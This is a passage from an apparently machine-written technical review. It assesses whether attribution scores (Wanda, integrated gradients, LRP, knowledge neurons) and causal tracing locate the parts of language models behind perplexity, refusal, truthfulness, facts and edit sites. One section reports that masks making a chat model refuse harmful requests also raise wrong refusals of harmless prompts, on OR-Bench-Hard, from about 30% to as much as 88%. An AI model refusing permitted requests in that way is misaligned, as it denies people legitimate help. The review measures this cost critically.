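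The pattern has exceptions in other models. Wanda's ranking was backwards in LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, where zeroing its lowest-ranked 30% did more damage than zeroing its highest-ranked 30%. In Gemma-3-12B, the activation scores did better than integrated gradients at first. Zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or by mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 15%, integrated gradients did better, with a perplexity of 69.0, compared with 680 for mean activation and about 15,100 for Wanda.

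### Stable rankings can be wrong

An easy way to check a score is to compute it on different samples of text and see whether the ranking changes. Wanda and mean activation give almost the same ranking each time, but they rank the rows badly. The typical size of a row's output depends little on the input passages, so the ranking hardly changes. For mean activation, the correlation between results on Wikipedia passages and general web text was 0.993.

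A stable score has little sampling noise, but it may still measure the wrong quantity, and more text cannot correct that. When Wanda scores were computed from 128 passages instead of 8, perplexity after zeroing the lowest-scoring 30% rose from 197,000 to 360,000. The same increase in text lowered perplexity from 123 to 98 for integrated gradients and from 1,092 to 830 for LRP. The more stable score can also be the better one, as integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and better at finding dispensable rows.

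### The right rows or the right layers?

Much of LRP's advantage over random rows comes from how many rows it selects from each layer. Zeroing random rows, with the same number from each layer as LRP selected, gave a perplexity of 459, compared with 830 for LRP's own selection. On Qwen3-8B, the perplexities were 649 for the random rows and 724 for LRP's. Within each layer, therefore, LRP was no better than chance at finding dispensable rows.

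Integrated gradients passes this test. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rows it ranked lowest gave 97.8, while random rows in the same layers gave 1,301. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 229 and 3,239. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus score's 66.1 and conclude that the allocation to layers does not explain the result. That holds for the consensus score and integrated gradients, but comparing LRP with its own control leads to the opposite conclusion.

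The allocation may also explain why mean activation does badly. The audit pools rows from seven kinds of matrix into one ranking. In each block of LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8,192 of the 43,008 rows (19%) belong to the two matrices that write to the running state. If their outputs are usually small, ranking by output size puts most of these rows at the bottom, and a 30% mask then removes nearly everything the block contributes. Ranking rows within each matrix would test this. The original Wanda also compares weights only within small groups, so the audit's results for its pooled version are weak evidence about Wanda as a pruning method.

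### Rows whose removal makes a model refuse

Refusal depends on less of the model than predicting Wikipedia text, which depends on nearly all of it. Eswar and colleagues tested whether the same scores could find rows whose removal makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. Their contrastive score is meant to identify rows that promote compliance mainly on harmful prompts. They built a separate mask for each of five topics from 64 pairs of prompts, then tested the masks on 500 harmful and 500 matched harmless prompts, using a classifier to identify refusals.

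Before the edit, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 49% of the harmful requests about hate and 2% of those about legal matters. After the edit, it refused 82% to 95% of harmful requests about hate and crime, whichever of the three attribution scores was used to choose the rows. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4.

For LRP, the team also ran three layer-matched controls per topic. The perplexities in this table belong to the LRP masks.

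| Topic | Rows zeroed | Perplexity | Refusal, LRP mask | Refusal, average control | Refusal, best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 13 | 81% | 27% | 39% |
| Crime | 2% | 13 | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult content | 1% | 13 | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Medical | 10% | 40 | 77% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 50 | 56% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The LRP masks beat all 15 controls, so LRP finds particular rows within the layers for refusal, unlike for general text. The evidence is strongest for hate, crime and adult content, where the edited model still writes fluently. On hate, the edit raised refusal by 33 points from the unedited model's 49%. Its 54-point lead over the controls overstates this gain because the random masks lowered refusal.

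The near-zero refusal of the medical and legal controls is harder to interpret, because zeroing 10% of rows at random may leave a model unable to write anything coherent, including a refusal. In the audit's separate test of random selection, zeroing only 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32. The team measured only refusal in the layer-matched controls, so general damage could explain the low refusal. They also ran these controls for only one score on one model. The LRP masks came from a search that the team did not repeat for the random masks.

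Results on a second set of harmful prompts, SorryBench, give weaker support. Eswar and colleagues use them to argue that the edit does more than teach the model to open its answers like a refusal. The attribution masks for hate and crime reached 76% to 98% on these prompts. But random selection reached 78% with its hate mask and 84% with its crime mask, and the crime result beat both integrated gradients (76%) and the consensus score (82%).

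### The cost of the edit

The edit is much less selective than it appears from the results on the matched harmless prompts. OR-Bench-Hard consists of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, and the unedited model refuses about 30% of them. After editing with the attribution masks, the model refuses between 57% and 88%. The LRP mask for hate raised refusal of harmful requests about hate by 34 points and wrong refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 48 points. The matched harmless prompts didn't reveal this because the team had used prompts of the same kind to build the masks, and had rejected any setting that made the model refuse too many of them. The rows seem to affect how the model treats anything that looks harmful, even well outside the mask's topic.

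The masks for hate and crime also reduce reasoning ability. The unedited model solves 51% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the masks lower that by 22 to 34 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fall by only 6 to 9 points. Much of the damage to reasoning probably comes from zeroing rows, whichever rows are chosen. Random masks for the same two topics lower GSM8K scores by 43 and 50 points, and masks chosen by mean activation lower them by 38 and 21, without making the model refuse more.

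With the LRP masks for medical and legal requests, the model's GSM8K accuracy fell to zero and its MMLU accuracy to 23%, slightly below guessing. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal in these topics, which forces a large mask, rather than to the choice of score. But integrated gradients needed only 1% of rows to reach 58% refusal on medical requests and 54% on legal ones, at a perplexity of 13. LRP produced more refusal on medical requests (74% in the same set of runs), but the model edited with integrated gradients still works.

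### An uneven comparison with activation

Zeroing the rows that the mean-activation baseline ranked highest was meant to increase refusal of harmful requests about hate, but it lowered refusal from 49% to 12%. This is weak evidence against activation scores in general, because the baseline used only the unsigned size of the activation. The attribution scores, LRP and integrated gradients, measured whether a row favoured tokens that begin a refusal or tokens that begin a compliant answer.

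Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts cannot make up for this, because matched prompts activate most rows about equally. The audit counts rows whose percentile rank differs by more than 50 points between harmful and harmless prompts. At most 0.01% of rows differ that much when ranked by mean activation, compared with 1.9% to 8.5% when ranked by the two attribution scores.

The comparison therefore doesn't show whether finding these rows requires gradients or only a signed score aimed at refusal. A fair baseline would aim the activation score at refusal too. For a feed-forward neuron, it could multiply the activation by how much more the neuron's value vector promotes refusal tokens than compliance tokens. It would then subtract the result on harmless prompts from the result on harmful ones.

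Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a signed score that needs no gradients. They average a block's output over responses that show a behaviour, subtract the average over responses that don't, and call the difference a steering vector, s. A neuron with mean activation μ_i and value vector v_i gets the score

g_i = cos(s, μ_i v_i)

A cosine ignores length, so a single neuron's score depends on the sign of its activation but not the size, and a barely active neuron can rank as high as a very active one. The edit shifts each value vector along s by an amount that grows with |g_i|, except for neurons with small scores, which it leaves unchanged. At equal performance on other tasks, this beat the strongest method of steering activations by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. Because the score determines both which neurons change and by how much, the result does not show how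 much of the gain comes from the choice of neurons. It also does not show how the score would compare with LRP if both used the same edit.

### Two masks that both work

LRP and integrated gradients mostly select different rows for the same behaviour. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows under each score. Of the rows in at least one list, between 3% and 6% were in both, for every topic in all four chat models they tested. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, each list has about 13,760 rows, and the two lists for hate share about 1,530. Two random lists of that size would share about 140.

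The team concludes that refusal is redundant, so that many different sets of rows can produce it. This is plausible, given how often backup components appear elsewhere, but the overlap alone does not establish it, because the 1,530 shared rows could account for much of the effect of both masks. Zeroing only the rows unique to each list would settle the question.

Neither integrated gradients nor LRP is better on every model. Integrated gradients produced more refusal in nine of ten comparisons on the two small LLaMA models, but each score did better in half the comparisons on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two matrices that determine the activations of feed-forward neurons contain 78% of LRP's top rows, only somewhat more than their 67% share of all rows.

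### Truthfulness, hate speech, personality and language

Studies of other broad behaviours have used different units, scores and interventions, and only some of them tried random units.

| Behaviour | How the researchers chose units | What they did to them | Effect of random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Signed integrated gradients | Set activations to zero | None on the target test |
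| Hate speech and gender | Effect of zeroing each neuron on related words | Set value vectors to zero | Not reported |
| Personality traits | How well a neuron's activation separates the traits | Set activations to extreme values | Not reported |
| Default language | Activation contrast times effect on the output | Shifted learned features | Small |

*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, the model chooses between a true and a false answer by picking the letter A or B. Each neuron's score, computed with integrated gradients, is its contribution to the probability of the right letter minus its contribution to that of the wrong one. The researchers kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of questions and checked them statistically on a separate half of the data. In Llama-3.1-8B,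 setting 37 such neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all six models.

This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter for the test, but weaker evidence that they encode truth. Four of the six models ended within one point of 50%, the score expected from guessing, and a model that could no longer match answers to letters would score the same. The results for OLMo-2-7B suggest some general damage of this kind. Its TruthfulQA score was already near 50% before the edit, and zeroing 655 neurons lowered it by only 1.4 points, but its MMLU score fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to guessing. Li and colleagues interpret the losses on MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA as a sign that the neurons serve truthfulness in general. However, an edit that harms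 multiple-choice answering would cause the same losses, and the study has no random control on those two tests. Asking the edited models to answer in their own words, or to pick the longer of two answers by letter, could separate the explanations.

The hate-speech experiment of Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, is a clearer case of possible general damage. They averaged the final states of GPT-2 large over 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the resulting vector back into the model. They then scored each neuron by how much the probabilities of hate-related words changed, up or down, when they zeroed it. After they zeroed the ten top-scoring neurons, the average log-probability of the correct last token on ten hateful sentences was −12.2, compared with −5.2 after zeroing the ten most active neurons and −1.1 after zeroing the ten with the highest activation times weight length.

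The edited model with the lowest figure did worse at ending a sentence than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would give −10.8. Kavuri and colleagues count this as the best result. The figure was also nearly the same for all ten sentences, between −11.6 and −12.6, as one would expect if the model no longer made much use of the sentence. The study doesn't report tests on neutral sentences or edits to random neurons, which would show whether the edit had anything to do with hate.

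Their gender experiment has a similar problem. Zeroing 11 "male" neurons reduced the model's accuracy at naming the gender of a biography's subject from 98% to 5% for men, and raised it from 95% to 99% for women. The neurons clearly affect which gender the model names. But a model that nearly always answered "female" would get the same two scores, so the result does not show that the model lost what it knew about men.

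Changing the neurons linked to a personality trait can shift a probe's reading of a model more reliably than it shifts the model's own answer. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each one describes, such as extraversion. They ranked neurons by how consistently a trait's statements produced the highest activations. Then they set the top 30% of neurons for one trait to very high values and those for another to very low ones. In layer 16, this moved the probe's answer to the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. Intervening across the whole model changed the model's own answer as intended in at most about half of cases, and the answer often switched to a third trait, usually extraversion. Intervening in layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's answer.

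Pushing 30 per cent of this model's feed-forward neurons, about 138,000, to extreme values could disturb the answers whichever neurons were chosen. The lack of a control with randomly chosen neurons therefore matters more here than for a mask of 37 neurons. The experiment also tests how the model classifies statements about personality, not the personality it displays in conversation.

Saha and colleagues report a stronger and more selective effect for language. They changed learned features instead of neurons, and only while the model was running. They measured the probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of a response. Steering towards Hindi raised this difference from −0.55 to 0.30, while steering the same number of random features raised it only to −0.49. Asking for an answer in Hindi raised it to −0.23. The steering barely increased the use of Spanish, and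 the score on other tasks fell by 0.01.

These figures need confirmation. In the paper's text, the method is only "expected to improve" the language measures, and the results table gives no spread across runs. According to the abstract, the method should also improve translation, question answering and summarisation, but the task score fell slightly. The experiment also does not show that features work better than neurons. The caption mentions a comparison with neurons chosen by the entropy score for language-specific neurons, but the table has no row for it.

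## Do the neurons that score highest for a fact store it?

In the best-known attempt to find the neurons behind single facts, Dai and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-base on 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. The facts covered 34 relations, such as capital, birthplace and employer, with an average of 8.63 differently worded fill-in-the-blank prompts per relation. They scored neurons only at the blank and kept roughly four "knowledge neurons" per fact, most of them in the top layers.

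The average of four neurons per fact comes partly from the procedure. The researchers first kept neurons that reached the score threshold on at least 70% of a fact's prompts, then adjusted this percentage for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons, so the count doesn't show that BERT uses only four neurons for a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

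Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35. Doing the same to neurons chosen by raw activation changed the probability by less than 2% in both experiments.

Such a fall is almost guaranteed, because each neuron's score already equals the drop in probability from zeroing it alone. A more independent test measured the knowledge neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on those with only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences. For the Dublin fact, the neurons responded most to sentences that describe Dublin as the capital and least to sentences that describe it as a good place to visit.

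### Rewriting and erasing facts in BERT

To replace an old answer with a new one, Dai and colleagues changed the value vector v_i of each selected neuron to

v_i − e_old + 8 e_new

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two answers. They left out neurons that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation shared. The edit changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

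This control is weaker than it looks because many random neurons are barely active on any given prompt. The edit changes the layer's output by m_i (−e_old + 8 e_new), where m_i is the neuron's activation, so editing a neuron with m_i near zero has almost no effect. The comparison therefore shows only that the chosen neurons are active on the prompts the edit is meant to change. A stronger control would use random neurons with similar activations.

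A second experiment tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the value vectors of 20 neurons per relation.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The edit damaged mainly the intended relation but did not erase it. If these perplexities measure the answers, the probability of a typical citizenship answer fell from about 1/28 to 1/38. For birthplaces and occupations, BERT gave the right answer a probability below 1/1000 even before the edit, so there was little to erase. The experiment also had no random control.

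### The same search finds neurons for grammar

Running the search on something other than facts helps test whether it finds stored knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, one neuron passed the search's filter for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another passed for most combinations with "this" or "that". Neither passed for determiners of the other grammatical number. Both were in the top layers, where the search also finds most neurons for facts.

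Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns though it can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers hold such patterns instead of knowledge.

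The edit shifted probabilities but seldom changed the model's choice. On the sentences with "these" and "that", BERT preferred the correct form 100% of the time before the edit and 94.8% after it. In three similar tests, the rate fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

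The grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts. The neurons it returns for facts could still store them, since the same layers could serve both purposes. The low rate of changed answers is stronger evidence that a handful of neurons doesn't determine the output.

The team's tests of rewording used ROME, which picks its layer by causal tracing, not by knowledge neurons. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of capitals and occupations, the edits succeeded on at least 96% of the original prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Reversal is a harsh test because a model may have learned the two directions from different sentences. That explanation fits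 the synonym failures less well. But those failures concern edits to feed-forward weights in general, so they can't show whether a saliency score picked the right neurons.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

A fact may also survive because other neurons can supply it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for groups of neurons where zeroing any part of the group has little effect on the answer but zeroing all of it has a large effect. They call these "degenerate" knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. To keep the search short, they tested only pairs, drawn from the knowledge neurons that made little difference when zeroed alone. They report finding such pairs in two multilingual models and in BERT and GPT-2.

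The search can miss the clearest cases, which are pairs of neurons that substitute perfectly for each other. If the score measures the effect of zeroing one neuron, both neurons score zero and neither becomes a candidate. Chen and colleagues use each neuron's activation on an altered prompt as the baseline instead of zero, so their search may find some of these pairs.

The pairs also had little joint effect when the same team tested them again. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), zeroing both members of a pair in GPT-2 lowered the answer's probability by only 0.9%. The study therefore allows groups of any size. It clusters knowledge neurons by how strongly they are connected and keeps the clusters that can each produce the answer without the others. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters cut the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, and suppressing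 all of them cut it by 55.6%.

Suppressing all the clusters also removes more neurons, so we would expect some of this difference. Facts with exactly two clusters allow a cleaner comparison. Suppressing one cluster cut the probability by 7.9% on average, so if the effects added up, suppressing both would cut it by about 16%, but the actual cut was 53%. This is consistent with each cluster partly compensating when the other is suppressed, although the experiment had no comparison with random groups of the same size.

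### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that all wordings of a fact share its neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they found the neurons for every wording separately and calculated

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / all neurons found for any wording

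They then called facts below a cut-off "inconsistent". Under all three versions of the score, 77% of facts were inconsistent in LLaMA3-8b, compared with 42% in GPT-2. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but it was low. In LLaMA3-8b, the inconsistent facts had an average consistency of 0.03, and even the "consistent" ones averaged less than 0.20.

Lists made with a hard threshold can differ even when the underlying scores are similar, so low overlap alone is weak evidence. The team therefore also zeroed the neurons' weights. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. The first three columns of figures measure whether the edit worked on the original prompt, whether it worked on rewordings, and whether it left answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Higher is better in all three.

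| Neurons zeroed | Original prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high and steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording left the fact almost untouched under other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings weakened the fact under those other wordings but doubled the model's perplexity. The third row uses a score that Chen and colleagues designed for this problem, which is a neuron's average score over the wordings minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Selecting neurons by this score kept three quarters of the effect on other wordings and avoided most of the rise in perplexity. The choice of neurons therefore matters a good deal, even though no choice reliably removed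 the fact under the original wording.

The team concludes that these neurons are tied more to the wording of a question than to a fact. They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activation of the matching knowledge neurons, and with it the probability of the answer. On this account, attention determines which neurons become active for a given wording.

### When zeroing the top neurons raises the answer's probability

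A replication in GPT-2 small produced the opposite of the effect in BERT. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) singled out 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer that seem to handle general features of text. Seven fire on 79% to 91% of all tokens, and many of the others push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh then ran what the paper describes as Dai's method on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in this layer for each prompt.

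On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons on each list belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared on the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter" and "Au". Balogh acknowledges that exceeding chance is weak evidence, because neurons that strongly influence most text will tend to appear on any such list. The repetition across unrelated facts is stronger evidence. Three of the eight neurons (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) also appear in Niu and colleagues' results for masculine pronouns in GPT-2, and a fourth (2173) appears in their results for singular verbs.

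Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed on two and fell by 2.1 points on one.

This is surprising because a high positive score under Dai's formula means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. Joint effects could in principle reverse the result. Suppose the right answer competes with two wrong ones, A and B. Two neurons push A and B in opposite directions, and each also lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5.

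| | Logit of right answer | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| First neuron zeroed | 0.5 | 3 | −3 | 0.08 |
| Both neurons zeroed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Zeroing only the second neuron is symmetric to zeroing only the first, so each neuron gets a positive score of about 0.26. Zeroing both raises the probability by 0.24.

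The example works only because the neurons cancel each other's effect on the wrong answers. Balogh describes neurons that mostly push in the same direction, towards common words. If a neuron favours "the" over "Paris", zeroing it alone should make "Paris" more likely, so its signed score should be negative, keeping it off the top of the list. A ranking by absolute value would put it at the top, and zeroing the top 20 would then raise the answer's probability, as the signed scores predict.

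A different score is therefore the more likely explanation. The calculation could have dropped the sign. It could also have used too few steps or moved all the neurons together, and in either case the score need not match the effect of zeroing one neuron. The paper gives no formula and no rule for signs, so the cause is unknown. Zeroing a neuron at every position instead of one cannot be the cause, because it makes no difference in the last feed-forward layer, where no attention follows. Scoring the logarithm of the probability cannot be the cause either, because it would not change the sign of an exact one-neuron score. Zeroing each of the 20 neurons alone and recording the direction of the change would settle the question.

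The replication also covered only one layer and left out the filter that keeps neurons shared across different wordings of a fact. The missing filter probably doesn't explain the repeated neurons, since a neuron that responds to every fact would easily pass it. Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons in BERT, and Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion extends to BERT.

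### Ten neurons that lower it

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found neurons that do support the answer when they used a score with an explicit sign. For a neuron with activation m_i and value vector v_i, the score is

S_i = log p(w | x + m_i v_i) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the running state just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and p(w | x) is the probability of the answer w if the model computed its prediction directly from x. The score needs no gradients. It measures the neuron's direct push towards the answer but doesn't account for what later layers do.

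Yu and Ananiadou tested Llama-7B on 3,141 prompts whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each prompt, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons and measured the probability of the right answer.

| How they chose the ten neurons | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability, S_i | 9.2% |
| Activation and the answer's rank in the neuron's vocabulary scores | 13.0% |
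| Length of the value vector | 21.3% |
| Activation times length | 22.6% |
| Activation | 22.9% |

Zeroing the ten most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely, so a large activation was again weak evidence that a neuron supports the answer. In GPT2-large, zeroing the ten neurons with the highest S_i cut the answer's probability from 7.1% to 3.4%. Yu and Ananiadou also ran a random control when they zeroed larger sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, zeroing 100 feed-forward and 200 attention neurons per prompt cut the probability by 99.6%, while zeroing 300 random ones cut it by well under 1%.

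These results don't contradict Balogh's, because the score, the models and the layers all differ. In Llama-7B, the selected neurons came from layers 17 to 31, not just the last one. The results also don't support integrated gradients, since the study didn't test that method.

Many of the neurons seem to promote a kind of answer more than a particular one. One feed-forward neuron in GPT2-large raises the scores of Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and several other countries. Zeroing it could lower the score of the right answer to many questions about countries, but the test of ten neurons measured only the effect on the target prompt.

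The answer also depends on earlier neurons that mostly don't promote it themselves. For each prompt, Yu and Ananiadou selected 1,000 neurons in shallow layers by how strongly they activate the later neurons that promote the answer. Zeroing them cut the answer's probability by about 95% in Llama-7B, compared with about 1% for random neurons. The model needs both groups to give the answer, so zeroing either one cannot show which holds the fact.

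### Influence, storage and a place to edit

There is good evidence that high-scoring neurons influence the answer, as long as the score keeps its sign and matches the intervention. Even in Balogh's experiment, the selected neurons affected the answer, though by suppressing it.

To store Ireland's capital, a neuron has to behave differently on questions about Ireland than on questions about France. Dai and colleagues' web sentences don't test this. They aren't compared with sentences about other capitals, so a neuron that responds to any statement about a capital could produce the same result.

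The 12 neurons that Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3-0.6B failed that comparison, because replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals left the right answer's lead intact. Setting them to their averages also had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects were almost perfectly additive (R² = 0.99), so neurons within the 12 compensating for one another can't explain the missing effect. These neurons influenced the answer but showed no sign of carrying the particular fact. Balogh copied activations from one country's prompt into another's, which transferred none of five facts. This agrees with Yavuz's result, but the test was very small and may have used unsuitable neurons.

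The evidence is against the narrow claim that the few top-ranked neurons store the fact. A fact could still be stored in feed-forward weights as a pattern spread over many neurons, none of them specific to it. Neurons could also give access to a subject instead of a single fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for such neurons by keeping the subject fixed and varying the question about it, whereas Dai and colleagues kept the fact fixed and varied the wording.

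The highest-scoring neurons can still be a good place to write a new answer if they are active mainly where the edit should act. In BERT, the knowledge neurons were about 25 times as active on sentences that state the fact as on sentences that only mention the subject (0.485 against 0.019). For neurons chosen by raw activation, the ratio was only 1.07, and an edit there would affect nearly all text. Positive and negative activations may cancel in these averages, and the knowledge neurons' ratio would probably be much smaller if the comparison were with sentences about other capitals.

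Removing a fact is harder, because an editor has to account for every wording that can prompt the answer and every set of neurons that can supply it. If an editor zeroed the four highest-scoring neurons for "Contact David Lewis at", the model might well still give his address when asked "What is David Lewis's email?". It should help to score neurons on many wordings and prefer those whose scores vary little, but zeroing a few neurons is probably too weak an edit for private data, since it succeeded about a third of the time in LLaMA3-8b.

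## Does a localisation result say which layer to edit?

Methods that rewrite facts usually edit a whole feed-forward layer rather than a few neurons, so their users have to choose a layer. The best-known way to choose one is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 together with the editing method ROME. Causal tracing changes the model's activations and measures the effect on the answer, so it is a stronger test than a saliency score, which at best predicts that effect.

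### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Hase and colleagues give the example of a prompt ending "Space Needle is in the city of". Tracing this prompt requires three kinds of run.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves every layer's output at every token.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
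3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the saved value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If restoring one layer's output raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of effects.

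Restoring a single feed-forward layer has too little effect to bring the answer back, so experimenters restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which blurs the localisation map. With a window of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layer 1 simply because more layers are restored.

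Localisation maps averaged over many facts look similar across models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same two sites in four models, one in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token and the other in late attention layers at the position of the answer. Results for single facts are less consistent. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

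### What ROME does at the chosen layer

ROME treats a layer's matrix of value vectors, W, as a memory. Let k be the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, so that the layer's output there is Wk. ROME first uses gradient descent to find an output v* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that it produces v* from k:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

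C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text, and it tells ROME which patterns of activation are common. On another prompt, with activations k′, the layer's output moves by the vector v* − Wk times

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This ratio is 1 when k′ = k and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects.

The calculation does not depend on where the model stored the old answer. The editor picks the layer beforehand. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the default is layer 6, chosen because of the average tracing result.

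### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

If tracing finds the right layer to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

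At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse when tracing attributed more of the fact to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and tracing alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variance must come from the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested and far lower at the last. This drop would happen regardless of where the model stores its facts, since ROME writes its change at the subject's last token, and after the last layer there is no attention block left to carry the change to the position of the answer. The near-perfect scores at the other layers also leave little variation for tracing to explain.

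Success on reworded prompts can vary more, but tracing helped only slightly more in predicting it. The layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also averaged success on the original prompt, success on rewordings and how well the edit left similar subjects unchanged. This average was somewhat negatively related to tracing at most layers. The main result also held in GPT2-XL, on a second dataset, and when they zeroed clean activations instead of restoring corrupted ones. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

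Perhaps tracing is of little use for writing a new answer but more useful for changing the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing goals. The table shows how much of the variance in success they could explain when they fine-tuned five adjacent layers, with a limit on how much each weight could change.

| Goal of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 77.5% | 77.7% |
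| Bring back the answer the model gave under noise | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Give the true answer although the subject is noised | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most with the last goal, which Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing. This goal has no practical use, but it has the same noised input and target as tracing. Even here, tracing added only 3.2 points, and only 0.3 with ROME as the editor. Someone editing a model would still do better to ignore the trace and always pick an early-to-middle layer. For private data such as David Lewis's address, the most relevant row is erasure, where tracing added almost nothing.

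### Restoring a state and overwriting a weight

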